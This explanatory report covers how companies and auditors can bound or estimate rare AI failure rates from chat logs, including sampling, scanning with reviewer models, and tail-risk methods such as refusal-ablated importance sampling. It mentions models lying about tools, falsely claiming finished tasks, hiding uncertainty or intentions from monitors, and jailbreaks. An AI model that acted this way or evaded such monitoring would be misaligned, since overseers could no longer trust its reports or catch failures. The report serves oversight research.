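Outside auditors usually cannot use a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let their anonymised chats be released.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would show a given kind of failure less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right about half the time.

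*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, which is a factor of about 11. If an outside auditor finds no failures in 100,000 such answers, allowing for an error of that size raises the upper bound from 3 to about 33 in 100,000. This allowance is rough, because the failure under audit may be harder to forecast than the ones in the test.

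On the raw measure that Sheahan and Carroll used, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for failures in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for other failures. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so few of them resembled long tasks with many tools.

Outside auditors also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grading model made forecasts of misaligned behaviour only somewhat worse on average, but for concealed uncertainty the error grew about threefold. A confident answer alone gives a grader little evidence that the model was uncertain.

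It is also unclear whether forecasts from WildChat are as accurate for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT. To find out, another company would have to compare the forecasts with failure rates in its own private logs.

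## How far the bounds reach at deployment scale

To find how many failures an upper bound on the failure rate allows, a company has to multiply the bound by the number of messages its service handles. At a rate of 1 in a million, a service that handles a billion messages produces 1,000 failures. A billion messages may be less than a day's use, given the billions of daily queries that Jones and colleagues mention.

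### From rates to failures and costs

The next table applies the rule of three to targets from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. The costs are based on round numbers chosen for illustration. Each log has 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including the instructions to the reviewing model. The model costs $1 per million tokens, or $0.002 per log, and a person needs one minute per log.

| Target rate | Clean logs needed | Failures still possible per billion messages | Cost of review by a model | Time for review by people |
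|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | $60 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | $600 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 | $6,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 | $60,000 | 500,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 | $600,000 | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 | $6 million | 50 million hours |

At these prices, a model can cheaply review enough logs to support a bound of 1 in a million, while the same review would take one person about 29 years of full-time work. The bound in the last row requires more logs than a billion messages provide, so the company would have to collect them over a longer period.

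The table assumes a reviewer that makes no mistakes. With the earlier sensitivity of 60% and false positive rate of 0.1%, the narrow instruction needs 5 million logs for a bound of 1 in a million, and people have to check about 5,000 false alarms. If each check costs $2, the total is $20,000, half of it for the checks. The broader instruction, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, needs only 3.3 million logs but raises about 67,000 false alarms and costs about $140,000 in total. A company with plenty of unread logs may therefore do better to read more of them with a narrow instruction, provided it has good evidence of that instruction's sensitivity.

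Measuring a rate takes far more logs than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs of a model, which would include about 100 failures. A sample of 300,000 with no failures can show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but not whether it is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 20 million.

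### The share of traffic reviewed

Let *N* be the number of logs in a month and *f* the fraction that the auditors review. A clean sample of *fN* logs limits the failure rate to about 3/(*fN*). Multiplying by *N* gives the number of failures that the month could contain:

3/(*fN*) × *N* = 3/*f*.

If a company reviews a fixed fraction of its conversations and finds no failures, the upper bound on the number of failures stays about the same as traffic grows. Suppose the invented service grows from 100 million to 10 billion conversations a month and the company still reviews 0.1% of them. It now reads 10 million conversations instead of 100,000, so the bound on the failure rate falls from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million. But that rate applies to 100 times as many conversations, so the company still cannot rule out about 3,000 failures a month.

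The same limit applies to longer periods. If the company reviews 0.1% of each month's conversations and finds no failures in the twelve samples, the year contains at most about 3,000 failures. As with pooled weekly samples, all of them could have occurred in one month.

For some failures, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, even one could matter. A sample of 0.1% would miss a single such conversation 999 times out of 1,000. To rule out *D* or more failures at 95% confidence, the auditors have to review a share of

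1 − 0.05<sup>1/*D*</sup>.

This is the exact zero-count formula with the number of failures in place of the number of logs.

| Number of failures to rule out | Share of logs to review | Conversations, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95 million |
| 2 | 78% | 78 million |
| 10 | 26% | 26 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300,000 |

Sampling saves a great deal of work when the company can tolerate 1,000 failures a month and almost none when it can't tolerate one.

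The number of failures also differs from the number of people harmed. If one in 100 users who get the dangerous advice stops taking a medicine they need, 3,000 failures a month mean 30 such users. The logs may not show what users did next, so auditors would need other evidence to estimate that share.

### OpenAI's stated limits

The limit that OpenAI gives for its deployment simulation, 1 in 200,000 messages, amounts to 5,000 failures in a billion messages.

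By the rule of three, showing that a known failure is no more common than OpenAI's figure of about 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 logs without that failure. Three of the study's four samples had only about 200,000 conversations each, which would contain one such failure on average at that rate.

Forecasts near this limit should be read with care because Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count before turning it into a forecast, which keeps every forecast above zero. A simulation of 200,000 answers with no failures would give a forecast of 0.25 in 100,000, while the 95% upper bound from the same answers is 1.5 in 100,000, six times as high. Extremism occurred in about 0.1 in 100,000 of GPT-5's real answers, while simulating the model gave 0.7 in 100,000.

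OpenAI also gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a run of a million is unlikely to include. The chance of even one case is about 10%. The invented service would have about ten of these failures a month, and ruling out that rate would take 30 million conversations without one.

OpenAI says an advantage of the simulation is that it can cover more behaviours by simulating more traffic, which uses computing power in place of manual work. But rare failures require a lot of computing power, because each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires ten times as many conversations. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on something only the new model can do. They and OpenAI still recommend targeted tests for the rarest and most serious failures.

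### Earlier results from safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. These systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten copies.

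Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which each repair made a program more reliable, and extended the trend until the program met the requirement. That would take 23 repairs, but the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why anyone would demand such a low rate. With one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. They then ask what a tester with no prior knowledge can conclude from a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. Their Bayesian answer is that it will run for another *t* hours without failing with probability

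*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After a billion hours without a failure, the chance of another billion is therefore only 50%.

For the invented audit, the formula gives a 0.1% chance that the month's other 99.9 million conversations are also free of the dangerous advice, which equals the fraction reviewed. The Jeffreys prior would give about 3%. The two results differ by a factor of 30, but under either prior the auditors should expect that the month contained at least one failure.

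Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that clear statistical evidence of their safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. For a target of one death per 100 million miles, for example, the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a death. The paper concludes that test driving alone is impractical and that developers need other ways to show safety.

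Time is the main obstacle to testing an aircraft system, which handles perhaps ten inputs a second and has to be tested at about that speed. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the same requirement would need just 16 days of testing. Log audits are closer to this second case, because millions of users supply a chatbot's conversations and many copies of a reviewing model can read them at once. A bound of 1 in a million, which few test programmes for physical machines could reach, may cost a chatbot company a few thousand dollars. But heavy traffic also produces more failures, so a failure rate of 1 in a billion, which could mean no accident in the lifetime of an aircraft fleet, could mean one failure a day in a large chatbot.

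### What other evidence can add

The usual reply to these results is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also know how a system was designed and how similar systems have performed, and this knowledge belongs in the Bayesian prior.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the reply in principle but doubt that it helps much. If a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the testers can run it for only 1,000 hours, they essentially have to believe that it meets the requirement before they start. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If ten products from the same company have all met the requirement, and the testers knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one also meets it is 11 in 12. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect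 a dramatic improvement.

Suppose the invented company has changed its chatbot's training and thinks it equally likely that the change removed the dangerous advice or left it at 1 in a million conversations. After 100,000 clean conversations, the probability that the advice is gone rises from 50% to only 52.5%. Raising it to 95% would take 3 million clean conversations.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and that it changes with technology. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

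A company can also design its system so that the model does not need to reach such a low rate. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear industry guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms. The invented company could likewise add a filter that blocks advice to stop a prescribed medicine, then audit what reaches users.

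### Scanning every log

If review by a model costs $0.002 per log, the invented company could scan all 100 million conversations for $200,000 a month. This would eliminate sampling error because the model would review every conversation in the frame.

Littlewood and Strigini write that by 2011, faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, and the main doubt was now about the *test oracle*, the mechanism that decides whether each result is right or wrong. In a scan of usage logs, the oracle is the reviewing model and the people who check its marks.

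If reviewers catch each failure independently with probability *s*, their sensitivity, a scan misses all *D* failures with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*D*</sup>. This is the formula for a finite month of logs with sensitivity in place of the fraction reviewed, so a scan that catches 60% of failures is as informative as a perfect reading of a random 60% of the logs. The table assumes that people have rejected all false alarms and no confirmed failures remain.

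| Sensitivity | Failures a month compatible with a clean 0.1% sample | Failures a month compatible with a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 28 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 8 |
| 60% | 5,000 | 3 |
| 90% | 3,330 | 1 |

Uncertainty about the sensitivity adds little to the bound. If the reviewers catch all 20 planted failures and the auditors again allow a 2.5% chance of error for each part of the calculation, a clean scan is compatible with at most two failures a month, compared with 4,400 for the sample with the same test.

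These small numbers depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Random sampling gives every failure the same chance of escaping review, whatever its kind. But a scan usually misses a failure for a reason, such as a language that the model reads badly, and the same reason may apply to thousands of others. Suppose an update causes 5,000 failures in one such language and the model recognises none of them. If people who know the language read a random 100,000 conversations, their sample would contain five of these failures on average, and would contain none less than 1% of the time.

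As with the flag, a second detector may miss the same failures as the first. Butler and Finelli discuss a similar safeguard in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions hides the mistakes of any one. In the best-known test, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot show whether failures are independent in extremely reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The invented company has the same problem with failures that both of its detectors miss.

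Sensitivity can also fall without any change in the detector. OpenAI warns that finding some kinds of misbehaviour depends on reading the model's written reasoning. If future models' reasoning is harder to read, or if they learn to hide their intentions, a scan could report fewer failures because it misses more of them.

False alarms become a larger burden when the company scans everything. A false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100,000 false alarms a month, which cost another $200,000 to check at $2 each. The broader instruction would produce 2 million, which would cost $4 million to check. With a sample, the company could make up for a narrow instruction by reading more logs. A full scan already covers every log, so the company can catch more failures only by raising the sensitivity and paying for the extra checks.

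Mistakes by the people who check the marks also add up. If the model catches 60% of 1,000 real failures and the checkers wrongly confirm 1% of the 100,000 false alarms, the count will include 600 real failures and 1,000 that never happened. To average less than one false confirmation a month, the checkers would have to wrongly confirm fewer than 1 in 100,000 false alarms.

If the checkers made no mistakes, the company could estimate the total by dividing the 600 confirmed failures by the sensitivity. A test in which the reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted failures would put the sensitivity between about 50% and 70%, so the estimate would range from about 860 to 1,200 failures. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the planted cases, so the company could narrow the range by planting more, but only if they resemble real failures.

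A scan is still better for finding individual cases, since it gives each failure a 60% chance of discovery, compared with 0.06% if the same reviewers read a 0.1% sample. The company could then repair the model or warn the affected users. But people would still have to read a random sample of the unmarked conversations to get a bound that does not depend on the detector.

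## Estimating rates too low for direct sampling

Each reviewed log provides one request, one answer and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the answer failed. Four recent methods try to estimate rates too low to measure by counting these failures. They use more information, such as how likely the model was to give a harmful answer or how close an answer came to failing. None has yet produced a failure rate for real traffic, though a company could apply some of the ideas to its own logs.

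### Chance in the answer and variety in the requests

A chatbot usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so the same request can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Each request therefore has its own probability of failure, and the failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all requests.

Suppose the average failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Every request might carry that risk, or one request in 100,000 might fail every time while the rest never do. Either way, the hypothetical service would have about 1,000 failures a month, and its logs would look much the same. If the risk is spread evenly, auditors could measure it by repeating a single request a few million times. They can't learn about the dangerous requests by repeating a harmless one if the risk is concentrated.

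### Sampling many answers to one request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how randomness affects a model's answers. The paper tested five open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests without jailbreaks. The second column of the table shows the results when each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and the third shows the results when it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness.

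| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*, which is inverse-probability weighting applied to answers:

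1. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. This gives an unsafe version of the model that refuses less often.
2. The unsafe version answers the request many times, and an automatic judge labels the answers.
3. Each harmful answer gets a weight: the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.
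4. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of answers, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer to this request.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the auditors would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

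Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few words, to keep a few answers from getting enormous weights. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeated sampling for similar accuracy. For most requests, an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers agreed with one from 10,000 ordinary answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading but harmless questions each.

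These checks cannot confirm the lowest estimates. The comparison left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, and a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would give that result 90% of the time. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to test with 10,000 answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside auditors could not use it on most commercial chatbots. Any mistakes by the judge also carry over into the estimate.

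The result is a probability for one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, the probability for one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but it reached 19% for the worst rewording. If only one user in 1,000 chose that rewording and the others used the original, the average would be 1.9 in 10,000, and the rewording would account for more than 99% of the harmful answers. An estimate based on the original wording alone would be about 200 times too low.

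### Extrapolating to the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, try to predict how dangerous the worst request will be among many more requests than they test. They call a request's probability of producing the behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*, and convert it into a score that rises with *p*:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, describes how such scores often behave. For many distributions, the share of requests above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If 1 in *n* requests scores above *ψ*, then

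ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Solving for the score gives

*ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and *p* = e<sup>−e<sup>−*ψ*</sup></sup> turns it back into a probability. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in their test set and then insert a larger *n*.

Under the formula, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 request in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, and 1 request in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −5 to −4, a factor of 0.8, so further tenfold increases in *n* give −3.2, −2.56 and −2.05. Here *a* is about −10.3 and *b* is about −29.8. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the second measured probability doubled.

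| One request in | Has a probability of at least | The same, with one measurement doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 550 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 31 |

Small measurement errors can have large effects, particularly on forecasts of how common a dangerous request is. For example, doubling one measurement changes the forecast for a request that fails at least one time in ten from once in about 1.6 billion requests to once in about 22 million, or 74 times as often. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

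In the main test, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in four models, fitted the formula to samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 requests were used to predict the result for 90,000. The extreme-value forecasts were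 too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Forecasts of how often a request would exceed a chosen probability were better, typically off by a factor of about six. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when every request gets one answer. This chance can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a model can calculate that without writing any answers. This leaves out the many other ways to give the same dangerous information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error for the worst request fell to a factor of about 1.5, but 100 answers can only measure probabilities of around 1% or more, so the failures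 in this test were much more common than those in the other tests.

The predictions never covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the test requests always came from the same source as the requests to be predicted. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but they did not test this. Their forecasts were also for requests written by a model to extract dangerous information, and such requests may be nothing like those of ordinary users.

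Angell and colleagues replaced the probability of a fixed sentence with their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was fairly easy because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and the random split meant that almost every question in the larger group also had several rewordings in the smaller one.

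### Learning which inputs fail

If failures come mainly from a few kinds of input, a program can learn to sample those more often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests this with school maths problems. Each of nine templates has blanks for names and numbers, which give about 100,000 versions. Three language models answered each version several times, and each model's most common response counted as its answer.

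The failures were very unevenly spread. One template asks how many of a juggler's balls are blue. A small open model from OpenAI had trouble multiplying by 2/7, and 82% of its failures on this template occurred when that was the fraction of blue balls, although it was only one of 31 possible fractions.

The *cross-entropy method* finds such patterns automatically. It starts with uniform sampling, then makes the values that appear in failed problems more likely to be drawn, and repeats this update ten times. The final sample includes some uniform draws, and inverse-probability weights correct for the unequal sampling probabilities.

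The juggling problem shows roughly how many draws this can save. The model's failure rate was about 3.4 in 10,000, so 100,000 uniform draws would contain about 34 failures. If half the draws used the fraction 2/7, the full sample would contain about 438 failures, but all except three would involve that fraction. The relative standard error would fall only from 17% to 11% because, as with flagged conversations, most of the remaining error comes from the few failures elsewhere. That reduces the draws needed by a factor of 2.5. The learned method reduced them by a factor of four to five by adjusting every blank in the template.

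Across all the tests, the learned sample typically needed 2 to 17 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for the same precision, although some templates gave no saving. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, which the model failed about 1 time in 1,000. Uniform sampling would have needed about 100 million problems to match the precision that the learned sample reached with about 660,000. Each problem required 16 answers, so generating fresh answers would have taken about 1.6 billion model calls with uniform sampling and 10 million with the learned sample. To keep costs down, the researchers drew repeatedly from a store of answers they had already generated.

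That saving depended on the vote among 16 answers. With four answers per problem, the learned sample saved almost nothing on the same template. Voting removes most of the randomness from the result, because a mistake that happens once in ten tries rarely wins a majority. The remaining failures come from inputs the model nearly always gets wrong, and these are easier to find. The paper warns that the method may work less well when there is only one answer, which is what a chatbot user normally sees.

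The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, but the lowest failure rate the method estimated was 0.017%. Most of the very reliable cases had rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. For some models and templates, the researchers found no failures and could only give an ordinary upper bound. The cross-entropy method can't improve on uniform sampling in such cases, because it has no failures to learn from. The invented company would have the same problem, because its sample was clean.

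The estimated rates hold only if every version of a problem is equally common. Real users don't choose all fractions equally often, and even in mathematics the rate would change if they asked about sevenths more.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method requires a measure of severity. The paper uses an answer's length and repetitiveness, since answers that run on for thousands of tokens waste computing power.

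To create a prompt, the method draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses the vocabulary of a second language model, the *surrogate*, to turn them into 40 tokens. The tokens need not form a sensible question. The tested model answers 1,000 such prompts, and the program keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as severe as the least severe of the 100. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it repeats the selection.

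Each step keeps a tenth of the prompts, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. The table shows the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the target is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Step | Answer length reached, in tokens | Share of prompts that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

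This took 3,700 prompts. Drawing the same number independently would have produced only about one answer of that length.

With one more step, the method could go lower. Four steps at 0.1 and a last one at 0.3 give

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000, from 4,600 prompts. If the prompts in each step were independent, the relative standard error would be about 20%, and direct sampling would need about 870,000 prompts to match it. The real error would be larger, because prompts made by altering the same original tend to get similar answers.

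Eshra and colleagues did not reach such low rates. Their lowest estimate was 2.3 in 10,000, and every run ended within four steps. In all four settings where they compared the method with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The choice of surrogate can change the estimate by up to a factor of about 100. One Nvidia model gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning gave an overlong answer to every prompt in the initial sample, which would make it unusable if real users wrote such prompts. Eshra and colleagues regard the results as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and say they are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

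The method would also be harder to use for dangerous medical advice, because it needs intermediate steps. A judge could supply them by scoring answers on a scale from "ask your doctor" to "stop taking it today". But selecting the most worrying early answers could lead the search away from the worst advice if that advice came mainly from long conversations that seemed harmless until the last message.

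### Using these methods with real logs

To estimate a rate in real use, a company has to know how common each tested request is among its users. It knows this for requests drawn from its own logs with known selection probabilities, even if it draws the riskier ones more often, but not for prompts written by a model or built from random numbers.

Suppose the hypothetical company draws 100,000 requests uniformly from its logs, along with the conversations preceding them. It owns the model, so it can use Angell and colleagues' method to estimate each request's failure probability from 500 answers. Suppose all the estimates are accurate and none is above 1 in a million.

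The company still cannot report a failure rate of 1 in a million. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 requests could have a higher probability of failure than any request in the sample. Those requests might fail every time, so without a further assumption, the upper bound on the failure rate remains about 3 in 100,000. Sampling repeated answers to each request removes the randomness in the answers, but only sampling more requests can reduce the uncertainty about what users ask.

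Repeating requests is also an inefficient use of the judge, which has to label 50 million answers. If it instead labeled 50 million different conversations and found no failures, the bound would be 6 in 100 million, assuming the judge catches every failure. Repeating requests makes more sense when real requests are scarce, as in a small pilot.

To estimate rates below the sampling limit from 100,000 requests, the company would have to assume that the riskiest requests outside the sample follow the same pattern as those inside it. It could partly test this by fitting the formula of Jones and colleagues to 1,000 of the requests and checking the forecast against all 100,000. But a forecast for the month's 100 million conversations would extrapolate by a factor of 1,000. No one has tested the method beyond that factor, even on much more uniform requests.

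Real traffic also mixes different kinds of requests. Suppose 500 of the month's conversations use a copied jailbreak that always works. The sample of 100,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary requests, and the fitted line would not reflect the jailbreak. The forecast could pass every test within the sample and still miss at least 500 failures. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic to update forecasts as new requests arrive. This would help with gradual changes, but a forecast could account for a new jailbreak only after the company had sampled a conversation that used it.

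Sampling many answers to the same request can be more useful after an audit has found a failure. Suppose the service has about 1,000 failures a month, and the company resends a typical failed request to the model several thousand times. If the model fails half the time, about 2,000 such requests a month account for the failures, and a filter might be able to recognise them. If it fails once in 1,000 tries, the failures come from about a million requests a month, nearly all of which got a safe answer. Blocking the few requests that failed would then do almost nothing, and the company would have to change how the model answers.
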